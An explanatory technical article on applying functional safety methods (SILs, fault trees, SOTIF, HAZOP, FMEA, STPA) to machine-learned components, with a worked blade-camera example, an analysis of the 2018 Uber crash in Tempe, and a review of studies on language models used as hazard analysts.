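# Combining machine-learning verification with hazard analysis and functional safety standards

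## Functional safety, fault trees and learned models: the background

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on a device responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) illustrates this with an electric motor. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is an example of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it doesn't detect or respond to anything.

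The main functional safety standard is IEC 61508, first published in 1998, with a second edition in 2010. Several industries have adapted it. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, IEC 61511 covers chemical and other process plants, and IEC 62061 covers machinery. Civil aviation has a separate family of documents with similar aims. All of these were developed for relays, valves and hand-written software. Manufacturers now also want to use neural networks and other models trained on data, for instance to detect a pedestrian, an obstacle on a railway track or a hand near a blade. Researchers can test such models, prove properties of them and supervise them in use, but it is difficult to turn the results into the kind of evidence that functional safety requires.

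### From a hazard to a required level of dependability

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm to people, property or the environment, such as a spinning blade or a vessel of gas under pressure. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A *safety function* brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. These definitions come from IEC 61508, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, also uses them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints that report without changes.

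The recommended way to handle a hazard is to design it out first, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to the user. Safety functions belong to the second step.

The 2004 guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock must cut the motor and apply the brake. The hazard analysis determines what this function must do. Once the cover rises by 5 mm, the blade must stop within one second, which an inspector could check with a ruler and a stopwatch. A separate risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on whether a failure would cause a bruise or the loss of a hand, and whether the cover is opened many times a day or less than once a month. In this example, the function must meet safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), the second of four levels.

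A pressure vessel makes the arithmetic behind a SIL easier to follow. In a later overview, IEC (2022) specifies an overpressure trip: a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, at SIL 2, with a risk reduction of 150. Suppose that without the trip the vessel would burst and kill someone once in ten years. Reducing that by a factor of 150 gives one death in 1,500 years. To achieve this, the trip may fail on no more than one in every 150 occasions when it has to act. Engineers call this figure the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), and they calculate the limit as

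PFD = tolerable accident frequency ÷ accident frequency without the safety function

which here comes to 1/150, or about 0.0067. The trip does nothing about severity. If the vessel does burst, someone still dies.

IEC 61508 divides the possible targets into four bands, each ten times stricter than the one below.

| Level | Risk reduction factor (low demand) | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
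|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

"Low demand" means that the function has to act no more than once a year, as an overpressure trip normally does. An interlock on a cover that operators open every day belongs in the last column. The two kinds of target differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has about that many hours (8,760), so they roughly agree for a function that has to act about once a year. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, a single device would fail dangerously about once in 1,140 years.

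A SIL applies to the whole safety function. For the trip, that means the pressure sensor, the controller and the valve together, so even a very reliable controller cannot compensate for a valve that sticks.

Cars and aircraft have their own scales, and neither starts from a tolerable accident frequency. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous situation by how severe the likely injuries are (severity, S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in that situation (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). The worst combination, S3 with E4 and C3, leads to ASIL D, the highest automotive safety integrity level. Each step down in any one rating lowers the result by one level, through C, B and A to "QM", where ordinary quality management is enough. Losing the brakes on all wheels typically rates D, and losing them on the rear wheels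 alone typically rates C. Headlights usually rate B and tail lights A.

In aviation, the development assurance level (DAL) depends on the severity of a failure's effects. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor effects, and level E is for no effect on safety. ISO 26262 contains no conversion from ASIL D to SIL 3, though suppliers tend to present the two as equivalent.

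### Calculating with a fault tree

A target of one failure in 150 demands is of little use unless someone can show that a design meets it. One of the oldest tools for this is the *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted "top event" down to the basic events that can cause it. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, date the method to the early 1960s and name the US aviation and nuclear regulators among the bodies that require it. The events are connected by gates. An AND gate's output occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does. In the paper's pipeline example, one form of corrosion needs water and at least one of hydrogen sulfide, oxygen or carbon dioxide.

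The overpressure trip has the same shape, with one AND gate and one OR gate. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

```
Vessel bursts
└── AND
    ├── Dangerous overpressure         0.1 per year
    └── Trip fails to act
        └── OR
            ├── Sensor fails           0.002
            ├── Controller fails       0.0005
            └── Valve sticks           0.004
```

The calculation runs from the bottom up. The trip works only if all three parts work, so its probability of failure is

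1 − (1 − 0.002)(1 − 0.0005)(1 − 0.004) ≈ 0.00649

which is almost the same as simply adding the three numbers. At the AND gate the probabilities multiply: 0.1 × 0.00649 ≈ 0.00065 per year, or one burst vessel in about 1,540 years. The trip achieves a risk reduction of 154 against a target of 150, so the design passes, though without much to spare.

A *cut set* is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is a *minimal cut set* if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. This tree has three minimal cut sets, each consisting of the overpressure and one failed part. Overpressure with a failed sensor and a stuck valve is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because either failure would be enough with the overpressure. Minimal cut sets show where money is best spent. The one with the valve accounts for about 62% of the total, so a better valve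 would achieve far more than a better controller.

Multiplying at the AND gate is valid only if the events are independent. If a power cut stops the vessel's cooling, which raises the pressure, and also disables the trip, the plant loses its protection just when it needs it, and 0.00065 is much too optimistic. Shared causes also undermine backup equipment. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several supposedly independent channels from a single cause.

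The tree also needs a probability for every basic event. For a valve, this can be estimated from records of other valves, but that method does not readily apply to software.

### Why hardware has a failure rate and software has a rulebook

IEC 61508 distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. A *random failure* is a hardware failure that occurs at an unpredictable time but at a measurable average rate, such as when a spring weakens or a contact corrodes. Engineers can't predict which valve will stick, but they can estimate how many will by observing a thousand of them for a few years. A *systematic failure* has a deterministic cause in the design or process and can be removed only by changing that design or process. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, quotes an ISO report that distinguishes systematic failures by their probability, which is 1 whenever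 their conditions hold.

Software faults are systematic. If a controller program misconverts the pressure reading whenever the sensor switches to a different measuring range, every copy will make that error at every switch, no matter how long it has been in use. Replacing the controller with another of the same model won't remove the fault, and two identical controllers will fail together.

The distinction between systematic and random failures is less clear than the standard suggests. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, found the definition of random hardware failure incomplete because it refers to degradation of the hardware. Morgan's counterexample was a few stray photons altering a bit in memory, which happens at a random time although nothing has worn out. The distinction still works for most purposes, and the standards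 rely heavily on it.

For hardware, engineers calculate a failure probability, as in the fault tree. For software, IEC 61508 contains tables of development techniques and measures, covering things like design reviews, coding rules and the thoroughness of testing, that become more demanding as the SIL rises. At lower levels it may be enough for tests to exercise every branch of the program, while at higher levels testers may have to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. The premise is that a stricter process leaves fewer faults. This is plausible, but it does not yield a failure rate, and the PFD that engineers report for the trip essentially describes its hardware.

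According to an IEC overview, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and the growing importance of systematic failures led to the concept of the SIL. The overview also quotes a British Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, in installation and commissioning in 6%, in changes after commissioning in 20%, and in operation and maintenance in 15%. The sample is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, in nearly two thirds of the cases the fault was present before the equipment entered service, and the most common fault was a wrong or incomplete specification.

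### What changes with a learned model

Suppose the manufacturer of the blade machine replaces the cover with a camera mounted above the blade, and a neural network must stop the motor whenever a hand comes near. The network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple threshold operations, and its parameters are the numbers, often millions of them, used in those operations. The developers collect images, label each one "hand" or "no hand", and run a training program that automatically adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match most of the labels.

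A *learned model* is a function whose parameters come from training on data, and a neural network is the usual example. A *learned component* is the model together with its pre-processing, its post-processing and the hardware that runs it. Much of the component is ordinary engineering. Its chip can fail at random like any other, and the code that does the multiplications plays much the same role as a software library. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, existing methods can often deal with both. But those methods were not built for the parameters, which hold nearly everything the component has learned about hands.

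The interlock's specification gave two figures, 5 mm and one second. An equivalent for the camera would have to describe every way a hand can look from above, including bare, gloved, wet, bandaged, half inside a sleeve, wrapped in a cleaning cloth or under a flickering lamp. Nobody can complete that list, which is largely why one would use a learned model here. In practice, the training images and the loss function (the formula that scores the network's errors during training) take the place of the specification. A tester therefore cannot trace a behaviour back to an individual requirement, and if no training image shows a blue glove, a reviewer cannot find the omission by reading a requirements document. Machine learning thus removes most of the specification, and specification was the weakest point in the British incidents.

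A neural network's code can be correct while its output is wrong. When the network classifies a blue glove as part of the workbench, every multiplication is correct, and a programmer will find no bug in the code. Code coverage does not help either, because a single image runs nearly every line of the program. A tester can therefore reach almost full coverage and learn almost nothing about how the network classifies gloves. Coverage is informative for conventional software because the structure of the program corresponds, at least roughly, to the structure of the problem, but most models trained on data lack this correspondence.

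An engineer can trace a conventional program's decision back through the code to see why the program made it. Reading a neural network's parameters does not provide this explanation, because the parameter file is a very long list of numbers, none of them labelled with a concept such as "glove". Researchers have tools that show which parts of an image influenced an output, but these explanations can be clear and coherent and still be inaccurate or incomplete.

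Learned models are also awkward to repair. In a conventional safety design, each identified risk has its own countermeasure, and engineers try to keep the countermeasures independent so that they can check each one separately. But adding pictures of blue gloves and retraining the network can change parameters throughout it, and the new version may do worse on bare hands in poor light. Even if the network stays the same, a new lamp or a replacement camera may produce images unlike those in the training set, an effect known as *data drift*.

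Not all learned models cause these problems. If training produces a linear formula with a handful of coefficients, an engineer can examine each one, compare it with known physics and then treat the formula like any other piece of design. The problems arise when a model is too complex to analyse this way, as neural networks usually are.

Under the definitions in IEC 61508, the blue-glove error looks like a systematic failure, because the same image gives the same wrong answer every time and only a change such as retraining will remove the error. Over a year of operation, however, the errors will seem random, because the images vary in ways that nobody controls or can fully describe. Safety engineers disagree about whether this justifies giving model errors a probability and putting them into a fault tree, and about whether a learned model can have a SIL at all.

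The standards offer limited guidance so far. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI as of 2024, and some explicitly forbade it. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects a third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft of its definitions volume, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for AI as a class of software technology, and IEC lists a clarification about AI among the changes to the scope of Part 1. Part 2 is still in development, with voting due to close on November 13, 2026, according to IEC's project timetable.

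Engineers who want to use a learned model can draw on four main kinds of evidence. Statistical testing runs the model on a large sample of realistic inputs and uses the number of errors to estimate or bound its failure rate in use. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, for example that no change in brightness below a certain size will alter its answer on a given image. Runtime monitoring adds a separate function that checks the model as it operates and triggers a safe response, such as stopping the blade, when a check fails. Data and process assurance examines how the developers collected and labelled the data and trained the model. A reviewer might check, for example, whether the images include a blue glove.

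## Identifying hazards when no component has failed

A fault tree that covers only broken parts omits the case where the blade machine's network mistakes a blue glove for part of the workbench, because nothing has broken. Someone has to think of that event before anyone can test for it, guard against it or estimate how often it will happen.

The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards in vehicles that have none of the faults ISO 26262 deals with. Its concepts apply just as well to a blade machine.

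### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A *functional insufficiency* is a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. An insufficiency of specification is something the developers left out of the specification or got wrong. A 2021 ISO draft of the standard gives the example of a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian in fog.

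An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when a specific condition in the scenario, called a *triggering condition*, activates it. When a car's software misses an object, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) includes in the triggering condition both the object and anything else that contributed, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. For the blade machine, the insufficiency is that the network cannot tell a blue glove from the workbench, and the triggering condition is a blue glove under the camera.

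ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different countermeasures. ISO 26262 covers departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, but with a learned model, the intended function is itself in doubt.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) found the standard's definitions circular. "Hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" all depend on "hazardous behaviour", which the standard describes only in those same terms. In practice, analysts have to decide for themselves which behaviour counts as hazardous before they look for its causes.

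ISO 21448 also divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a bare hand in good light, which the network detects | Area 4: an untested tattooed hand, which the network would detect |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a blue glove, once a tester has found the problem | Area 3: a blue glove, before anyone has thought of it |

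The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. Finding the glove problem moves it from area 3 to area 2, and fixing it moves it to area 1. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They must also allow for dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. Operators might wear gloves for 5% of the working day but for 90% of the time they spend cleaning the blade, when their hands are closest to it. Using the 5% figure would understate the risk by a factor of 18.

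### HAZOP: guide words on a data flow

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team divides the plant into sections, states what should flow through each one, and combines each flow with guide words such as NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE and OTHER THAN to identify possible deviations, such as "NO flow" in a cooling pipe. For each deviation, the team lists possible causes and consequences, notes the existing safeguards and decides whether to add more.

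Software has data flows instead of pipes. This is how part of a HAZOP might look for the flow "hand detections" between the network and the motor controller:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No detection although a hand is present | Glove colour missing from the training images | Blade keeps turning |
| MORE | Detection although no hand is present | Crumpled cloth resembles a hand | Needless stops, so operators disable the camera |
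| PART OF | Detection covers the palm but not the fingers | Labellers drew their boxes around palms | Controller overestimates the distance to the blade |
| LATE | Detection arrives after the time limit | Processor overloaded | Blade stops too late |

Deviations are as easy to list for an object detector as for a pipe, but their causes are much harder to list. A pipe can lose its flow in only a few ways, whereas almost anything about an image might cause a missed detection. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, therefore use a modified HAZOP for the sensing and understanding parts of an autonomous system. Its deviations reflect the limits of sensors, including the effects of the environment, and the characteristics of the learned models. It is meant to find errors in the system's picture of its surroundings that could lead to a dangerous decision. A separate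 analysis covers decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect.

HAZOP can miss hazards that arise from a wrong design intent, a limitation that matters for learned components. A HAZOP table lists deviations from the design intent, so it will stay empty if the system follows a wrong intent exactly.

### FMEA: failure modes of the training process

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's parts. For each part, engineers list the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure on the whole system, the likely causes and the means of detection. They often score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and address those with the highest combined scores first.

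This is of little use for the individual parameters of a neural network. An engineer can write "parameter 48,210 is too large", but the effect depends on millions of other parameters and on the image. The Bureau of Indian Standards text points instead to a *process FMEA* of training, which treats each step of the work as a part that can fail. The goal is to find and remove sources of bias and limitation before deployment. An illustrative version for the blade camera could include these entries:

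| Training step | Failure mode | Effect on the model | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect images | All images come from one workshop | Misses gloves used elsewhere | Compare images with a list of gloves on sale |
| Label images | Labellers skip half-hidden hands | Misses hands inside sleeves | Second labeller on a sample |
| Split the data | Frames from one video land in both training and test sets | Test score is too high | Split by video, not by frame |
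| Train | Loss function treats a missed hand like a false alarm | Too many missed hands | Measure the two error types separately |
| Convert for the chip | Rounding changes the parameters | Borderline detections disappear | Repeat the tests on the final hardware |

The same text mentions classification FMEA, a variant for components that recognise and classify their surroundings. It also lists what a fault model for machine learning should take into account: the training, validation and test data, the model, the learning process, and the link between the machine-learning and safety life cycles.

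A process FMEA gives reviewers a concrete list of things to check, and the blue glove clearly belongs on it. However, FMEA normally considers one failure at a time. A network might detect blue gloves in good light and bare hands in poor light but miss blue gloves in poor light, and no single row would show this. The analysis also ends at the model, so it would miss a bad rule in the code that uses the model's output.

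### STPA: unsafe control actions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts by examining how a system is controlled instead of how its components might fail. It builds on an accident model by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems arise from unsafe interactions among components that each work as designed.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure: who or what controls the process, with which actions and on what feedback. Next they take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the action "stop the blade", these could be:

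- **Not provided:** the controller does not stop the blade when a hand is near.
- **Provided when it causes a hazard:** the blade stops halfway through a cut and jams, and the operator reaches in to free it.
- **Wrong timing or order:** the stop command comes after the hand has reached the blade.
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** the blade restarts because the operator's sleeve now hides the hand.

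For each *unsafe control action*, the analysts write a constraint that would prevent it and work out what could cause it. One common cause is that the controller's internal picture of the process is wrong. In the sleeve example, the network may have made no error, but the picture contains no hand because the developers assumed that a hand that wasn't visible wasn't there.

A German study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), used STPA to look for triggering conditions. The analysis produced 103 causal scenarios, of which 55 were possibly connected to such conditions. Those filtered out were mainly faults in physical control units and communication networks, which fall under ISO 26262. STPA thus covered both kinds of cause, but the analysts had to sort the results afterwards. The study also found that STPA's distinction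 between a faulty control algorithm and a deficient process model was not useful, because the possible causes were the same. These counts do not measure how many triggering conditions the analysts overlooked.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car with driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

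| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
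| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Several design decisions delayed the software's reaction even though it detected the pedestrian early. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history and restarted its prediction, so it never recognized that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated objects in the "other" class as stationary. It normally predicted movement from an object's likely goal, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their observed movement, but only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

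Because Uber worried about false alarms, the software added a further delay by suppressing braking for one second after it recognised an emergency. It did not alert the operator during that second. If the car could then no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of collision 2.6 seconds before impact. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits and with no delay, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop. Detection was therefore early enough for the car to stop in time, but the prediction was wrong.

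In ISO 21448 terms, the missing provision for jaywalkers was an insufficiency of specification, and the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

A HAZOP could have found part of this. Applying the guide word NO to "tracking history" would prompt the team to ask when the history might disappear, and applying OTHER THAN to "object class" covers a pedestrian classified as a vehicle. But the team would have needed to list tracking history as a flow. The missing goal is harder to find because, if the design intent is that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, a pedestrian elsewhere who has no assigned goal is not a deviation.

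An FMEA of the classifier would surely have listed "pedestrian misclassified", and a process FMEA of training might have revealed a shortage of images of people pushing bicycles. Either analysis might have missed the rule that discarded the tracking history, which applied after classification. They would have been even less likely to identify the one-second suppression, because it worked as designed.

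STPA comes closest to identifying these hazards. One of the first unsafe control actions an analyst would write is "the software does not brake when a person is in the car's path", which applies wherever the person is crossing. Asking why the software might not brake leads to the incorrect prediction, and then to the prediction's rules about goals and history. Another unsafe control action, "the software brakes too late", leads to the suppression of braking. The control structure also includes the human operator and Volvo's own emergency braking. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency but received no alert when suppression began, and Uber's system switched Volvo's braking off. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

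This comparison has the benefit of hindsight, and an STPA team could also have written only "a pedestrian at a crosswalk". The choice of method probably mattered less than the lack of a serious analysis. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

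### Tracing an error back to its cause

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA identify what could go wrong. To prevent it, developers also need to know where an error comes from. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapts a standard account of how faults lead to failures. Applied to the blue glove, the chain looks like this:

```
Root cause       No blue gloves among the training images
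    ↓
Insufficiency    Network cannot tell a blue glove from the bench
    ↓            + triggering condition: blue glove under the camera
Model error      Output is "no hand"
    ↓            + post-processing does not catch the error
Failure          Blade keeps turning
```

Root causes in Burton's model include insufficient knowledge of the possible inputs, a shift between the training data and the conditions of use, and the machine-learning model's architecture. Software bugs and hardware faults follow a similar causal chain, but Burton leaves them to existing functional safety methods.

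The chain separates two kinds of countermeasure. Design-time measures, such as adding glove images, act on the root cause or the insufficiency. Operation-time measures, such as a plausibility check on the output, keep an error from becoming a failure. Engineers can follow the chain forwards, as in an FMEA, from a type of insufficiency to what it could lead to, or backwards from a failure they found in testing.

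Working backwards from an error to its cause is harder. When a tester sees the network miss a blue glove, the cause could be the colour, the material, the lighting or the angle of the wrist, and the network's parameters will not readily show which. If the developers guess wrong, they may add a thousand pictures of blue gloves without fixing the problem.

### What an operational design domain contributes

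The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. For the blade camera, it might specify indoor use, a minimum light level, a fixed camera position and a list of approved gloves. Hazard analysts then know which scenarios to consider. If blue gloves are on the list, the network must detect them; otherwise, something else must keep them away from the blade.

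Burton expresses this as a contract between assumptions and guarantees:

for every input *i*: if A(*i*) holds, then G(*i*, M(*i*)) must hold

Here A stands for the assumptions about the environment, M(*i*) is the learned system's output and G is the guarantee, for example that the system detects any hand within 20 cm of the blade. Since nobody can check every input to a realistic system, Burton replaces the absolute requirement with a probability:

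P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ acceptance criterion

This probability depends on the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. Suppose the network misses 1% of blue-gloved hands and 0.01% of all others. In a workshop where 1% of hands wear blue gloves, it misses about 0.02% overall. In a workshop where 30% do, it misses about 0.31%, roughly 15 times as many. Both workshops could fall within the same ODD. Burton notes that for something as complex as driving, nobody can know this distribution perfectly, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

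An ODD also works only if it is enforced. Uber limited testing in Tempe to speeds of up to 45 mph, urban and rural roads other than highways, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage outside the mapped routes, but operators were responsible for enforcing other limits, such as those on weather. The crash happened on an approved road, in dry conditions and at a permitted speed. The NTSB's account of these restrictions does not mention where pedestrians might cross. A written statement that pedestrians may cross anywhere would have contradicted the software's assumptions, and the conflict could have been found before road testing.

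McDermid and colleagues add that a system will not always stay within its intended domain. Their process therefore includes a separate phase that covers safe behaviour outside that domain when handing control to a human is impractical or unethical.

### Why the list is never demonstrably complete

All three methods can be exhaustive only with respect to a description that people wrote. A HAZOP team can apply every guide word to every flow, an FMEA team can go through every step, and an STPA team can consider all four types of unsafe control action for every command, but the flows, steps and commands all come from that description. A complete table will therefore still lack tracking history if the description leaves it out.

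More data does not solve this either. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) points out that a practical dataset is finite, whereas a real environment usually has an unbounded set of possible events. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the software still contained the assumptions about pedestrians.

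A risk model often labels only some of a system's possible states as safe or dangerous. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes two ways to treat the unlabelled states. Engineers can allow them until they find a danger in them, or forbid them until they have shown them to be safe. The second approach is safer, but it can be too restrictive. For example, a blade that runs only when the camera sees an empty bench could never cut anything. Most learned systems therefore operate with some unlabelled states, and developers have to limit the risk by testing, monitoring and collecting reports from the field.

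### Language models as hazard analysts

Hazard analysis is slow and produces a lot of structured text, so engineers have started to use large language models for it. The results depend heavily on the task.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test among these studies. It uses 3,000 hazard analyses collected from industrial car projects, all about one malfunction in which the car accelerates or drives when it should not. Certified engineers wrote the originals. Nine language models received a description of the traffic situation and three worked examples. They had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, and rate severity, exposure and controllability, the three ratings that determine the ASIL.

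The models were very good at identifying the people at risk, with scores mostly above 0.9 out of 1. They did poorly on the ASIL, where the best macro-F1 was 0.261. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. The configuration with that score got 41.5% of the levels right. Simple hand-written rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 model-prompt combinations. On controllability alone, the rules outscored 13.

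In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts judged this easy to control (C1), which gave ASIL B. The model rated it C3, the hardest to control, and so assigned ASIL D. Overrating the hazard would have cost money, but underrating one is more serious because a hazard rated "QM" gets no special safety requirements. The models wrongly gave this rating to 14.9% of the cases that should have had an ASIL, and to 41.0% when prompted to write out their reasoning first.

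Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but cannot yet classify risk reliably. Even the descriptions seem to need caution. In their test, the best model scored only 0.2 out of 1 for the causal chain behind the hazardous event. The models often left out relevant details, such as a curve or a slippery surface. The test itself may account for part of the low score. In one published example, the experts' text mentions a downhill road that is missing from the printed scenario. The ratings also involve judgement, but two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, so disagreement among experts is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

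Fault trees are easier to check. In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), an engineer asked Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system with three components, of which two must work. The system fails when any two components fail, so it has three minimal cut sets: A with B, A with C, and B with C. Copilot's tree omitted B with C. If each component fails independently with a probability of 0.01, the system's failure probability is about 0.000298, but Copilot's tree gives about 0.000199, which is about a third too low. An engineer can spot the missing cut set at once in a tree this small, but not in one with three hundred components.

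Omissions are the main difficulty in reviewing these drafts, because a missing entry leaves nothing on the page for an engineer to question. According to *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025), the only way to check for omissions is still to compare the output with the source material by hand, which uses up some of the time the model saved. Kroll and Berzins also note that people who supervise automated systems tend to become over-reliant on them and lose skills through lack of practice. A reviewer who reads polished drafts all week may therefore stop looking for omissions.

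Studies of STPA and HAZOP also suggest that large language models cannot yet be relied on to analyse hazards alone. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own and found weaknesses in both, though ChatGPT generally gave more comprehensive answers. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) calls for better reasoning and training on domain-specific data to make automated HAZOP studies more reliable. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, automated as much of an automotive hazard analysis as they could and still considered expert review crucial. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy on real STPA models,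 but their tool helps engineers complete and trace an analysis, which is a narrower task than producing one from scratch.

To address omissions, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, use a program that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. A language model must either fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots prevent the model from skipping "too late" for a braking command, for example. But the model also writes the list of controllers and commands, and if it leaves out the human operator, the program creates no slots for the operator. An engineer with limited review time should probably start with that list.

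## Putting a learned model into a fault tree

Once a hazard analysis lists "the network misses a hand", a fault tree needs a probability for it. It isn't obvious what that probability would measure, because a neural network gives the same answer to the same image every time. Some safety engineers think the number is meaningful and use it in their calculations, while others think it is harmful because it makes a design fault look like a random failure.

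### Why a deterministic model can have a failure probability

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) argues for using a number to represent a learned model in a fault tree. The argument assumes that the model's parameters are frozen after training, so the model is a fixed function. The argument doesn't apply to a model that keeps learning in use, because its function may change.

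Every input also has a correct response, so the possible inputs divide into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. This division never changes, and nothing so far is random.

The randomness comes from the inputs. Nobody decides which image will reach the blade camera next, but some images are more common than others, and the operational profile gives each one's probability. The model's wrong answers then have a long-run frequency, which is the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong:

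P(failure) = Σ error(*x*) × P(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*

Here error(*x*) is 1 if the model's response to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. As an invented example, suppose the blade camera could only ever see five images of a hand near the blade:

| Image | P(*x*) | Network's answer | error(*x*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand, good light | 0.700 | Hand | 0 | 0 |
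| Bare hand, poor light | 0.200 | Hand | 0 | 0 |
| White glove | 0.080 | Hand | 0 | 0 |
| Blue glove, good light | 0.015 | No hand | 1 | 0.015 |
| Blue glove, poor light | 0.005 | No hand | 1 | 0.005 |

The failure probability is 0.02. It would drop to zero if the workshop replaced its blue gloves with white ones, even if the network stayed the same.

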